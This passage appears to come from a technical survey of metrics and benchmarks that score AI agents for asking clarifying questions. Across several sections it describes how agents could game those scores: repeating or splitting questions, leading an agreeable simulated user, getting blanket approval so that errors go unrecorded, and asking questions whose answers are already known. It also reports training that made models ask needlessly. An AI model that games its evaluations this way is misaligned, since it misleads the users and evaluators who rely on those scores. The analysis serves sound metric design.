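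GLM-5.1 passes about as many tasks as Gemini 3.1 Pro with a much lower Ask-F1. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, the leaderboard page, attributes this to GLM-5.1 asking fewer questions and using the answers more efficiently. But the published precision and recall imply that GLM-5.1 asked more questions than Gemini, about seven per task compared with 4.7.

The leaderboard ranked eight models by pass@3, with four sharing first place. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest score of the four, 27.7%, with a margin of error of 5.3 points. GPT-5.5, which scored 29% in the paper, was not among the eight. Scale Labs, which runs the leaderboard, lists newer models such as GPT-6 Astra on its other benchmarks, so these results describe an earlier generation of agents.

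### Repeating and splitting relevant questions

An agent can exploit the Ask-F1 formula by asking about blockers it has already resolved. These questions still count as relevant, so they can raise precision, which is calculated over questions, without changing recall, which is calculated over blockers.

Suppose an agent finds four of five blockers with 14 questions, ten of them irrelevant. Its precision is 4/14 and its Ask-F1 is 0.42. If it then asks ten more questions that repeat its relevant ones, 14 of its 24 questions are relevant and its Ask-F1 rises to 0.67, although it has learned nothing new and the person has answered ten more questions. The spamming agent in the published example could raise its score from 0.145 to 0.81 by adding 200 repeats.

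Splitting a question works the same way. If the agent asks about each of its four blockers in three parts, and the judge accepts every part, it has 12 relevant questions out of 22 and an Ask-F1 of 0.65. The judge accepts a partial question if a helpful person would naturally give the full answer in reply, so it would probably accept some of these parts.

The published results show no sign of either trick. For four models, Trinh and colleagues give the number of questions per task. Multiplying that by precision gives the number of relevant questions per task, and multiplying recall by the average number of blockers gives the number of blockers resolved. If agents were gaining from repeats, there would be more relevant questions than resolved blockers.

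| Model | Tasks | Questions per task | Relevant questions | Blockers resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-codex | SQL | 1.0 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5.4 | SQL | 1.7 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | SQL | 6.6 | 2.35 | 2.36 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | SQL | 4.5 | 2.44 | 2.44 |
| GPT-5.3-codex | Software | 1.5 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5.4 | Software | 1.8 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Software | 2.7 | 1.28 | 1.29 |
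| Claude Opus 4.6 | Software | 4.7 | 1.24 | 1.23 |

The two numbers agree in all eight cases, apart from rounding. Either these agents almost never repeat an answered question, or the scoring program counts each blocker only once. Either way, the scores in the table are not inflated. Which explanation is true would matter to a developer who trains or tunes an agent on Ask-F1, and running a repeated question through the benchmark's public code would show which it is.

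The first section gave only the question counts for Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.3-codex on the SQL tasks. The table also shows how many blockers each model resolved. Gemini asked 5.6 more questions per task and resolved 1.8 more blockers, or about three extra questions for each extra blocker.

Counting each blocker only once closes the loophole. The score is then always 2b/(n + B), and ten repeats lower the first agent's score from 0.42 to 0.28. This version also reveals the metric's implicit penalty for asking. If the next question has a probability q of resolving a new blocker, asking it raises the expected score from 2b/(n + B) to 2(b + q)/(n + 1 + B) only when q is above b/(n + B), which is half the current score. An agent scoring 0.42 should therefore ask only if that probability is above 21%, while an agent scoring 0.80 should require more than 40%. The threshold rises with the agent's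 score, although the burden of a question and the damage from an error have not changed.

### Every task needs a question

All 300 HiL-Bench tasks contain at least three blockers, so none of them tests whether an agent can refrain from asking questions when a request is complete. An agent that starts every task by assuming something is missing will always be right, although precision still penalises any irrelevant questions it asks within a task.

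A follow-up experiment bears on that assumption. In *HiL-Dynamics*, Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026) ran coding agents in their makers' own software, first with default settings and then with instructions that encouraged asking. One version of the instructions required the agent to ask, even if the code implied an answer, or fail the task. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, went from asking 0.5 questions per attempt to 4.7, and its pass@3 rose from 7.3% to 53.3%. Anthropic's Claude Code asked only 0.9 more questions per attempt, and its pass@3 reached 12.0%.

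The tuned agents also received a custom tool for asking, so the wording may not explain the whole gain. The gain is real for tasks with hidden gaps. On a complete task, the same instruction would make an agent ask about things it could look up, and the benchmark would not record the harm from those needless questions.

HiL-Bench could be adapted to provide the missing test, because Trinh and colleagues already ran every task a second time with all the hidden information supplied. If the agent had ask_human in those runs too, every question it asked would be needless, and an evaluator could average the results from the two sets of runs, as Liu and Han did for function calling. LHAW already includes some of this contrast, because agents succeed at some of its 285 tasks without the missing information.

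### Asking early and asking late

An agent that sends one batch has to choose when to send it. When Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the SQL requests and the ask_human tool, but no access to the database or its documentation, the agent's recall fell from 61% to 11%. Most of the loss was in missing and ambiguous information, which the agent could notice only after seeing the data. Recall fell least for contradictions, since they often appear in the request itself.

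Suppose these rates hold in the running case, every question is relevant, and each message costs k. A batch at the start would catch 11% of the 20 errors and cost k + 178. An agent that explores and asks as it goes would catch 61% and cost 12.2k + 78. The early batch costs less only if a message costs more than about 8.9, nearly as much as an error. The comparison is rough because removing the tools also prevented the agent from doing any other work, but the gap is large.

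A better plan might be to explore first and then send all the questions together. HiL-Bench would penalise this because each message can obtain only one answer. The rule prevents an agent from inflating its score with a 100-question message, but it also discourages behaviour that a busy supervisor would probably welcome.

Waiting has its own cost. Gulati and colleagues, whose results on early clarification came up in the previous section, also supplied the missing information later in the run. These are the pass@3 rates for two kinds of information, the goal of the task and the input data to use:

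| Benchmark and missing information | Never supplied | After 10% of the run | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, goal | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| MCP-Atlas, input | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, goal | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, input | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 |

On MCP-Atlas, whose tasks take only 6 to 20 actions, most of the benefit of knowing the goal is gone 30% of the way through the run. The benefit fades more slowly on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of coding tasks. Gulati and colleagues conclude that clarification after the midpoint is worse than none. That fits the late input data on MCP-Atlas, but on SWE-Bench Pro every kind of information still helped at 70% and 90% of the run. Each row is based on only 18 to 28 combinations of task and model, so small differences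 mean little.

A charge per message encourages an agent to delay its first question until it has more to ask. This is probably the wrong incentive for questions about the goal. An agent could reasonably send one message at the start to confirm the goal and another after it has looked at the data, and a two-part charge would let it do so with one extra interruption charge.

Gulati and colleagues ran 300 sessions of simulated office work in which information was missing and agents could choose to ask for it. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, and its first question came 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and never more than once per session. Gemini 3 Flash did not ask in any of its 100 sessions, so on these tasks it was a never-ask policy. Claude completed 11% of its sessions and GPT-5.2 completed 3%, but the two models differ in too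 many ways to attribute the gap to their questions.

### Turning the metric into a training reward

An agent trained on a score may exploit weaknesses in it that untrained agents don't. Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B, an open-weight model, to ask better questions on HiL-Bench tasks. They replaced Ask-F1 with a reward that gives feedback after each question. A question that targets a blocker adds 0.3, and one that is irrelevant or asks again about a resolved blocker subtracts 0.1. At the end, the agent receives a reward equal to the share of blockers it has found.

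From the per-question charge alone, an agent whose questions are relevant with probability q gains an average of 0.3q − 0.1(1 − q) per question, which is positive when q is above 25%. The final reward lowers that threshold. On a task with five blockers, each new blocker adds another 0.2, so a relevant question is worth 0.5 and the break-even point is 0.1/0.6, or 17%. With three blockers, it is 14%.

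| Behaviour on a task with five blockers | Ask-F1 | Training reward |
|---|---|---|
| Asks nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Asks one relevant question | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| Finds four blockers with 14 questions | 0.42 | 1.0 |
| Does the same, then repeats ten questions | 0.67 | 0 |
| Finds four blockers with 50 questions | 0.15 | −2.6 |
| Finds all five with five questions | 1.00 | 2.5 |

The training reward fixes the loophole in the published formula, because an agent no longer gains by repeating questions. It handles never-ask less well. Trinh and colleagues add a gate that sets the final reward to 0 if the agent finds no blocker, to prevent it from learning not to ask. The gate changes nothing, because the share of blockers found is already 0 in that case. An agent whose questions are relevant less than about one time in six still gets a higher reward by staying silent, and early in training it could learn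 to stop asking before it learns to ask well.

*HiL-Bench* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that training raised Qwen3 32B's Ask-F1 by 28 percentage points on SQL tasks and 17 on software tasks. Precision and recall both improved on tasks held out from training, so the model did more than raise its rate of asking. Its pass rate also rose, although the reward has no term for solving the task. A model trained only on SQL tasks asked better questions on software tasks, and vice versa.

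Trinh and colleagues conclude that the model learned to detect uncertainty it could not resolve. The transfer between domains supports this, but the same judge is used in both, so the model might also have learned what kind of question that judge accepts. Each domain had only 30 held-out tasks, all of which contained blockers. Running the trained model on tasks without blockers would help distinguish the two explanations.

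### A reward that pays for asking everything at once

AskBench provides some evidence about complete tasks. In *When and What to Ask*, Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026) built it by converting questions from mathematics, medicine and general reasoning tests into short conversations. Half of the 800 items, called AskMind, leave out facts needed for the answer. In the other half, called AskOverconfidence, the user confidently states something false that the model should correct. Each item has a checklist of the missing facts or false claims.

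They trained two versions of a model with 7 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-7B, one for each kind of item. On every turn before the last, the reward is:

- −2.0 for giving a final answer
- −0.8 for a message that asks about nothing on the checklist
- 0.8 for one that covers part of the checklist
- 1.0 for one that covers all of it

On the last turn, a correct answer earns 1.0, a wrong one loses 1.0 and another question loses 2.0.

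A message that covers the whole checklist earns the full 1.0, however many needless questions it also contains, so an always-ask policy that puts all its questions in one message scores as well on that turn as perfect asking. The printed formula also does not account for earlier turns, so a model that repeats a complete set of questions earns another 1.0. Answering before the last turn loses 2.0 even when the model has everything it needs, which is worse than the 0.8 lost by asking a pointless question.

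Asking everything at once can work well on these tasks because the gaps are in the question itself. Zhao and colleagues tested a prompt that makes a model list its questions before it answers. A model given this prompt resolved every missing fact in 50% of the AskMind conversations that reached an answer, compared with 12% for Gemini-2.5-Pro without such a prompt. The model trained on AskMind reached 68%, and its accuracy rose from 33.2% before training to 61.5% after.

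Training also produced needless questions. The share of AskOverconfidence conversations in which the model asked at least one question after it had resolved everything rose from 0.8% before training to 46.3% after training on such items. The version trained on AskMind did this in only 3.0% of AskMind conversations, so the reward did not cause the problem everywhere.

A third test, IN3, mixes vague tasks with clear ones, so its published rates give a balanced accuracy for each model:

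| Model | Asks when vague | Answers directly when clear | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 64.7% | 100% | 82% |
| Trained on AskMind | 94.1% | 62.5% | 78% |
| Trained on AskOverconfidence | 100% | 50.0% | 75% |
| Always-ask | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Never-ask | 0% | 100% | 50% |

By this measure, training moved the models towards always-ask without making them better at telling vague tasks from clear ones. The evidence is thin, because there may have been as few as eight clear tasks: all the published rates on them are multiples of one eighth. If there were eight, the drop from 100% to 62.5% is a difference of three tasks. Zhao and colleagues describe the change as a more conservative habit of asking first, which developers could adjust if questions carry a high penalty. One way would be to include some complete questions in training and reward the models for answering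 them immediately.

Neither trained version became a constant policy, since both answered at least half of the clear tasks directly. Untrained models can come closer to one. The Decoder's *AI models would rather guess than ask for help, researchers find* describes ProactiveBench, which gives models images they cannot identify without help, such as an object hidden behind blocks. In 16% of cases where prompts hinted that help was available, models kept requesting it until they ran out of steps. Some also chose meaningless requests, such as rewinding the video when the task was to recognise a sketch, as readily as useful ones.

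ProactiveBench then trained two models with a reward that was higher for a correct answer than for a request. Both became more accurate than all 22 models in the original test. The size of the difference between the two rewards also matters. If a wrong answer earned 0 and a request earned 90% as much as a correct answer, a model that was 80% sure would still earn more on average by asking.

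## Leading questions and questions whose answer is already known

An agent can ask every question separately, be charged in full for each one, never repeat itself, and still learn nothing. It can word a question so that the oracle agrees with what it already planned to do, or ask a question it already knows the answer to, and both habits look cooperative in a transcript.

### What a leading question costs

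"I'll book the 9 a.m. flight, all right?" is a leading question, and "Which flight do you want?" is not. Suppose that the oracle approves a wrong plan with probability g when the agent asks in the first way. The question prevents an error only if the oracle objects, so it is worth q(1 − g)L on a decision where the chance of error is q. The break-even rule becomes

q > c / ((1 − g)L).

If the oracle approves half of all wrong plans, the threshold in the running case doubles from 10% to 20%. The example agent asks on 16 of the decisions that need help, and a share g of those errors now gets through, in addition to the 4 it misses. Its total cost is

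24 + 10(4 + 16g) = 64 + 160g.

The agent scores worse than an always-ask policy with neutral questions when g exceeds 0.225, and worse than never-ask when g exceeds 0.85. If the oracle approves everything, the agent is charged for 24 questions and still makes all 20 errors, for a total of 224.

That penalty appears only if the score counts the true reward. Some evaluations instead treat the oracle's approval as success, so errors go unrecorded when the oracle is agreeable. The agent could ask once whether the user is happy for it to use its own judgment throughout. If the user says yes, the recorded cost is 1, compared with 20 for perfect asking, but the true cost is 201. Raising the charge per query doesn't help, because perfect asking takes 20 queries and getting blanket approval takes only one.

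Proposing a plan is still acceptable. A person can often check a proposal faster than answer an open question, and an objection is just as informative. The score can and should penalise false agreement without penalising the wording.

### Which oracles an agent can lead

| Oracle | Can wording change the answer? | What an agent can still exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Numeric reward | No | Queries about rewards it already knows |
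| Stored answers | Only through the step that matches question to answer | Broad questions that match several answers |
| Simulated user writing freely | Yes | Agreement, volunteered details, blanket approval |
| Person | Yes | Haste, or too much trust in the agent |

In active reinforcement learning, the agent queries by flipping a switch and sees a number, so it can't word a question to lead the answer. Agents built on language models usually question a second language model that plays the user. *MemAudit* (2026) argues that only a synthetic user lets the evaluator fix the hidden facts in advance and control exactly what the agent can find out. According to *VitaBench 2.0* (2026), the difficulty is that the simulated user needs enough information to hold a realistic conversation but must not give away what makes the task hard. The benchmark therefore keeps the user's preferences out of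 the simulator's context and prepares the replies to information requests beforehand.

Even when a benchmark stores its answers in advance, its rules determine how much one question can reveal. In the VagueBench benchmark from *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026), the simulated user reveals a hidden detail when a question matches it, but only once, so repeating a question gains nothing. If the question matches nothing, the user gives a vague reply drawn at random from a fixed pool, which offers no clue about what is hidden. A question that matches several details gets all of them in one reply, so an agent charged per question should combine its questions. HiL-Bench, by contrast, answers at most one part of a combined question.

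A simulated user told to answer sparingly can still reveal several details at once. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) instructed its simulator to answer only what the assistant asked, one detail at a time, and then audited 667 answers for each of two assistants. Two or more hidden details appeared in 31% of the answers to one assistant and 20% of the answers to the other. The simulator volunteered only 1% and 3% of the details it gave. The assistants had asked for more than 80% of them by topic, naming a subject but not the particular property. The extra details came from broad questions, and a metric could account for them by charging for each detail in the answer.

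A simulated user can also know more than the person it plays. *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?* (2026) had models rate products while playing people with little knowledge of the field. It paired each obscure real product with an invented twin, such as psyllium husk and "Psyllyer humb", to test whether facts the person could not know changed the rating. The paper warns that a simulated customer who has seen the database or the correct solution could leak that knowledge in the same way and become unnaturally helpful. This extrapolates from ratings to conversations, but it is plausible.

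### How agreeable simulated users are

The largest comparison with people comes from Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They took 165 airline and retail tasks from τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, and replaced its simulated customer with 451 human participants. The same agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose models among the 31 simulators than with people.

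The simulated customers were polite, rarely pushed back and gave more specific information than people did. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its turns, compared with 15.3% for people. Another simulator, UserLM-8b, averaged 4.8 identifiers, such as names and order numbers, per turn, compared with 2.6 for people.

For a metric that charges for queries, information in the opening message matters more than politeness. If the user's first message already settles 10 of the 20 decisions that need help, the metric charges never-ask 100 in the running case instead of 200. Never-ask then ties with always-ask at c = 1, although neither policy has changed.

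Zhou, Sun and colleagues tried to correct one simulator, GPT-5-mini, with a prompt based on their findings. Some of its habits became more like people's, but its score on a 100-point index of overall similarity fell from 70.9 to 64.6. A fixed correction to the agent's score wouldn't work either. *Lost in Simulation* (2026), which also used τ-bench's retail tasks, found that simulated users make agents look too good on moderately difficult tasks and too bad on hard ones. Changing the model that plays the user changed agents' success rates by up to 9 percentage points.

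People are imperfect oracles, and their approval is a different measurement from the true reward. Participants in the first study played a part from written instructions. They rated as successes 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench had marked as failures, and they rated 33% of the marked successes as failures or only partial successes. Some of this disagreement comes from faults in τ-bench and from correct refusals, which a pass-or-fail mark handles badly.

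Realism scores can miss bad behaviour in a simulated user, so a high score may not be enough reason to choose a simulator. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*. They replayed real working sessions with a simulated user, then again with one of ten deliberate faults. One fault was an instruction to approve broken work, another was to favour a particular agent, and a third moved requirements that should have emerged later into the opening messages. Three earlier sets of realism measures detected six, five and six of the ten faults. None of them detected favouritism, and their combined scores were higher for the users told to approve broken work.

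The study's own measures detected all ten faults, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the same people designed the faults and the measures. The measures of group behaviour also did no better than chance at telling a clean group from one in which half of the replays had the fault of approving broken work.

A more direct check is to estimate g. The evaluator can ask the oracle about plans known to be wrong, once in neutral wording and once in leading wording, and count the approvals.

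### ATRBench: keeping the answer away from the simulated user

*Ask Now, Use Later* (Wu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) introduces ATRBench, which tests whether an assistant asks about lasting preferences that the current task does not need but a later one will. The benchmark is built so that the model playing the user has no preference to leak. Its 20 simulated users each have between 11 and 19 hidden rules, 284 in total. One kind of rule is to answer "tentative" when an invitation clashes with something unresolved.

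In the learning phase, the agent works through 568 everyday tasks while the user is present, and it may ask about preferences. The user then goes offline, and the agent faces one test task for each rule. Wu and colleagues kept a test task only if a model given the rule usually passed and a model without it usually failed. A program checks the agent's first relevant action, so a later correction doesn't count.

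Three models handle a question. The Router reads each message to the user and decides whether it contains a question about a lasting preference. If so, the Classifier compares the question with the user's hidden rules and reports a hit only if one of them covers the situation and settles the choice. The third model plays the user and writes the reply without seeing the rules or the Classifier's result. It leaves a placeholder, which the software fills with the stored answer after a hit or with the fixed deflection "no strong preference there - your call" after a miss.

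An agent gains nothing by asking a leading question here, because if it proposes the wrong habit and the Classifier finds the matching rule, the stored answer contradicts the proposal. In one published trace, Gemini 3 Flash sent a message for the user and then asked whether messages of that kind should always start as drafts for review. The answer it suggested happened to match the user's rule about sensitive messages.

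The fixed deflection misleads the agent when the Classifier overlooks a match, because it tells the agent that the user has no strong preference when the user does. In a manual check, 10 of 100 reported hits and 4 of 100 reported misses were wrong. Wu and colleagues give the Classifier's recall as 95.7%, but that figure comes from a sample with equal numbers of hits and misses. The actual runs had 479 hits and 4,359 misses. At the same error rates, about 174 good questions received the deflection and about 431 received the right rule, so recall is closer to 71%. This estimate is rough because it relies on only four errors found among the 100 misses checked.

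### What happened when agents had to ask

Wu and colleagues ran eight models in four conditions. In the default condition, the agent had no guidance about preferences. In the second, it was told that it could ask about preferences and should weigh the user's patience against future errors. In the third, always_ask, it had to ask exactly one such question in every learning session. In the fourth, it received the relevant rule without asking. All figures are percentages, and the first four columns give success on the test tasks.

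| Model | Default | May ask | Must ask | Given the rule | Forced questions that hit a rule | Rules found by forced questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 15.0 | 13.3 | 24.9 | 88.6 | 9.4 | 12.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22.2 | 28.7 | 32.1 | 92.5 | 8.9 | 15.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 15.6 | 26.6 | 25.8 | 91.0 | 8.7 | 14.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 20.1 | 32.0 | 26.5 | 96.7 | 6.0 | 11.3 |
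| Qwen3.6-Plus | 20.3 | 19.4 | 25.3 | 93.0 | 8.1 | 10.3 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 20.4 | 21.3 | 18.2 | 82.5 | 4.2 | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 20.0 | 21.2 | 23.9 | 89.5 | 8.6 | 14.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 23.7 | 23.2 | 26.5 | 93.0 | 10.4 | 13.3 |

Seven models obeyed the instruction to ask and averaged roughly one question per session, but only 6.0–10.4% of those questions hit a rule. MiniMax M2.7 mostly ignored the instruction and asked in about one session in eleven. Forcing an agent to ask determines when it asks but not what it asks about. When Claude Opus 4.7 could choose whether to ask, it did so in about one session in seven, and 22.4% of its questions hit a rule, compared with 8.9% when it had to ask every time.

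The low hit rate is partly due to the benchmark's design. The learning tasks do not point to any particular rule, and a sensible question about a preference outside the user's list counts as a miss. Some preferences were also visible without a question. One of the researchers audited 100 rules and found 19 for which the learning tasks repeated a choice consistent with the rule at least twice.

Forced asking still raised success on the test tasks for seven of the eight models, because that measure has no penalty for questions. Wu and colleagues define an objective that includes such a penalty, but the published success rates leave it out. The per-user averages of 28.4 learning sessions and 14.2 test tasks allow a rough estimate of its effect. If Claude Opus 4.7 asks nothing by default, forcing it to ask adds about 29 questions and 1.4 correct decisions per user, or 20 questions for each error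 prevented. When it may choose, it asks about 4 questions and gains 0.9 correct decisions, or a little over 4 questions per error. In the running case, an error counts as much as ten questions, so selective asking is better than never asking, while forced asking is worse.

Both versions would look better over a longer period, because a real preference would apply to many later tasks instead of one. The smaller differences between conditions may also be noise. Most results come from a single run, and when Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment three times for two of the models, some conditions varied by several points.

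An agent with a long enough checklist could find most of the rules. *Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation* (2026) argues that existing benchmarks for interviews and medical consultations reward this kind of exhaustive questioning. It proposes a simulated person who reveals information in stages, depending on how well the agent asks, and withdraws after a clumsy question. A checklist would no longer work, but the score would then depend on the designer's idea of how to ask well, and an agent could learn to imitate that manner without asking about anything more useful.

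### Asking where the answer is predictable

An agent that wants to appear consultative can ask only about things it already knows. It might confirm the name of a file that the user has just typed, for example. Three measures treat this habit very differently in the running case:

| Policy | Asking rate | Share of its questions that were needed | Loss prevented minus charges | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
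| Never-ask | 0% | undefined | 0 | 200 |
| 24 questions, none needed | 24% | 0% | −24 | 224 |
| One obvious question | 1% | 100% | 9 | 191 |
| Example agent | 24% | 67% | 136 | 64 |
| Always-ask | 100% | 20% | 100 | 100 |
| Perfect asking | 20% | 100% | 180 | 20 |

A metric that rewards the asking rate gives an agent that asks 24 needless questions the same score as the example agent, which also asks 24, even though the needless questions leave the user worse off than never-ask would. If a metric scores only the questions asked, an agent that asks one obvious question scores higher than the example agent, as it did on loss prevented per query.

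DiscoBench has a measure of the second kind. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (Tao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) presents 211 research questions that an agent answers by searching the web in several steps, called checkpoints. The researchers made 463 of the checkpoints ambiguous. For example, a question might mention a studio's award-winning game when two of its games have won awards. If the agent asks about the ambiguity, a simulated user gives a prepared clue, such as the name of the award.

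The question-accuracy measure, CE-A, is the number of checkpoints where the agent asked the right question divided by the number where it asked any question. A companion measure, CE-B, has the same denominator and also requires the agent to get past the checkpoint. These are results for four of the eleven models when nothing in the prompt warned them about ambiguity:

| Model | Questions per task | CE-A | CE-B | Detection F1 | Correct final answers |
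|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Max | 0.07 | 94.7% | 89.5% | 16.0% | 12.3% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 0.84 | 93.8% | 89.2% | 61.9% | 43.1% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview | 0.81 | 87.8% | 82.2% | 64.5% | 40.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 0.61 | 78.6% | 60.7% | 39.6% | 16.1% |

Qwen3.6-Max ranks first of the eleven on both question measures and last on final answers. It asked only about 15 questions in the whole benchmark (0.07 per task), so one more badly aimed question would have lowered its CE-A by roughly 5 points.

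Tao and colleagues acknowledge this. They describe Qwen3.6-Max as good at asking once it decides to ask but weak at deciding whether to ask, and they report other measures besides CE-A and CE-B. Final accuracy covers every task, and the checkpoint pass rate divides by all the checkpoints in a task, including those the agent never reached, so both reflect the consequences of not asking. They also report the number of questions, tool calls and tokens used, though none of their scores subtracts a charge for these.

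Detection F1 is in between. It counts ambiguous checkpoints where the agent failed to ask, but only if the agent reached them, so an agent that goes wrong early has fewer chances to miss. F1 also has the weakness described in the section on scoring the decision to ask. The published figures imply that slightly more than half of the checkpoints the models reached were ambiguous, so an always-ask policy with well-aimed questions would have an F1 of about 70%, higher than any of the eleven models scored without a warning.

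### Unpredictable answers and useful ones

One possible fix is to give credit only for answers the agent could not have predicted. Information theory measures unpredictability in bits, where a fair coin toss has 1 bit and a certain outcome has 0. Suppose each question below has two possible answers, the agent acts on the more likely one if it doesn't ask, and the metric charges 1 per question.

| Question | Chance that the agent is mistaken | Bits | Loss if mistaken | Value of asking, after the charge |
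|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two equally good hotels? | 50% | 1.00 | 0 | −1 |
| Which account to charge? | 15% | 0.61 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Which folder to save in? | 5% | 0.29 | 10 | −0.5 |
| Is it safe to delete this backup? | 5% | 0.29 | 1,000 | 49 |

A metric that rewarded questions by the bits of information they yield would rank the hotel question first and give the backup question no more credit than the folder question. But an answer can improve a decision only if it is uncertain in advance, the agent might act differently after hearing it, and the difference matters. So a good assistant will sometimes ask for confirmation even when it is 95% sure of getting it.

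The evaluator also has to decide whose prediction of the answer to use. An agent that is confidently wrong would rate the answer as predictable, even though asking that question would be more valuable than asking almost any other. If the agent reports its own probabilities, it can make an obvious question look valuable by claiming to be unsure.

### Counting the decisions where the agent stayed silent

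The simplest way to repair a measure like CE-A is to enlarge its denominator. Dividing the right questions by all the ambiguous checkpoints the agent reached would give Qwen3.6-Max about 9% instead of 94.7%, but this is the hit rate, which always-ask maximizes. Dividing by every decision and giving credit for correct silence produces accuracy, on which never-ask gets 80% in the running case. Including unreached checkpoints in the denominator covers those an agent misses by failing early, but it counts a failed search as a failure to ask.

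Measuring the true reward on decisions where the agent doesn't ask avoids the need to label them. ATRBench does this by giving every rule a test task, whether or not the agent asked about it. In a benchmark with stored answers, the check takes almost no extra work. When only a person can judge the outcome, it uses up the attention that the metric was meant to save, so an evaluator may have to check a random sample instead. A small sample can easily mislead. The example agent makes 4 errors on the 76 decisions where it doesn't ask, and a random sample of 20 of those decisions has a 29% chance of containing no errors.

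A third option credits each answer by how much it improves the agent's action. After charges, the example agent's total is 136. Needless questions get no credit and are still charged 1 each, so adding them lowers the total. The credit has to be summed, because an average would again favour the policy that asks one obvious question.

It is hard to know what the agent would have done without the answer. In DiscoBench, nine models all reached the same 146 ambiguous checkpoints. On average, they passed 93.4% of the checkpoints where they searched and then asked, 56.5% where they made a few searches and guessed, and 51.9% where they searched more before guessing. But the models chose where to ask, so the difference may partly reflect which checkpoints they chose.

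An evaluator could remove that doubt by withholding the answers to a random half of the questions and making the agent act without them. For the example agent, this would leave a small sample of 12 unanswered questions and about 8 errors. An agent trained on the difference between its results with and without answers would also gain by acting badly whenever no answer came, so its losses on those decisions have to count against it too.

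Weighting by stakes matters when some errors cost more than others. Suppose that one of the 20 errors in the running case costs 105 and the other 19 cost 5 each, which keeps the total at 200. The example agent still asks on 16 of the 20. Its total cost is 44 if the large error is among those it prevents and 144 if it isn't, but its hit rate is 80% in both cases. Weighting each hit by the loss it prevents gives a rate of 90% in the first case and 40% in the second.

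Someone has to set those weights, and a single decision can then dominate the result. If the agent can see which decision carries the large loss, it can also follow another trivial policy, which is to ask only there. That policy has a total cost of 96 and beats always-ask without requiring the agent to judge its own chance of error. An evaluator who weights by stakes should therefore include a baseline that asks wherever the stakes are high.

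## What a scoring rule must satisfy, and where the requirements conflict

The failures described so far suggest seven requirements for a score that charges for queries. They apply when a query carries a smaller penalty than an error and only some decisions need help. Otherwise, always asking or never asking is the right policy and should rank first.

1. Floor. From the need rate and the query price, the evaluator can calculate an expected score that no constant policy or random mixture exceeds and that perfect asking does exceed. This excludes reward alone, because always-ask ties for first place.
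2. Needed questions. Getting help on a decision the agent would otherwise get wrong raises the expected score. This excludes the official function-calling score, under which asking earns nothing.
3. Break-even. The policy with the highest expected score asks exactly when the chance of error exceeds c/L, where c is the real burden of a question. This excludes accuracy, which favours silence at a 40% chance of losing 10 points.
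4. Grouping. Merging, splitting or repeating questions changes the score only by the burden it really saves or adds. This excludes a flat charge for a message with 100 questions in it.
5. Idle questions. A question that changes no action never raises the score. This excludes credit for leading questions and for confirming what the agent already knows.
6. Silent decisions. The true reward counts on every decision, including those where the agent did not ask. This excludes measures on which one obvious question earns full marks.
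7. Reference. The zero point and the scale do not depend on the agent under test. This excludes the gain over an agent's own unaided run, which can rank a weak agent above a strong one.

A designer can meet most of these requirements at once by making the score the negative of the total cost, with questions charged at their real price. Four requirements then follow immediately: a needed question saves L − c, the break-even rule minimises the expected cost, an idle question loses c, and an error costs L whether or not the agent asked. The floor also follows, as a later calculation shows. The designer must still decide how to charge for grouped questions and which scale to use.

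Economists have stated the grouping requirement as axioms. Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz (2018), in *The Cost of Information*, assume that two independent experiments together cost the sum of their separate costs. Zhong (2018), in *The Indirect Cost of Information*, uses a weaker condition, sub-additivity, under which obtaining information in one step costs no more than obtaining it in two. Sub-additivity arises when the person gathering the information can choose the cheapest sequence of steps, because they would split combined questions to avoid any surcharge on them.

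The two-part charge from the section on batching meets Zhong's condition. It is k per message plus d per item, so the total is m(k + d) for m separate questions and k + md for one combined message. The difference, (m − 1)k, should equal the interruption that combining the questions spares the person. If combining them spares no interruption, k should be 0, which makes the charge additive.

The charge for a query should not depend on what the agent believed beforehand. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) argues that information with a market price or a physical cost of production should cost every buyer the same, whatever their prior beliefs. A supervisor spends the same amount of time on a question whether the agent was 50% or 95% sure of the answer.

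### Checking the common metrics

Machine learning has a similar checklist for metrics that evaluate classifiers that can decline to answer when their confidence is low. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) sets out five requirements for these metrics and compares the existing ones with them. One requirement, monotonicity, is that the score should improve if the classifier becomes more accurate, or its confidence becomes a better guide to its errors, and nothing else changes.

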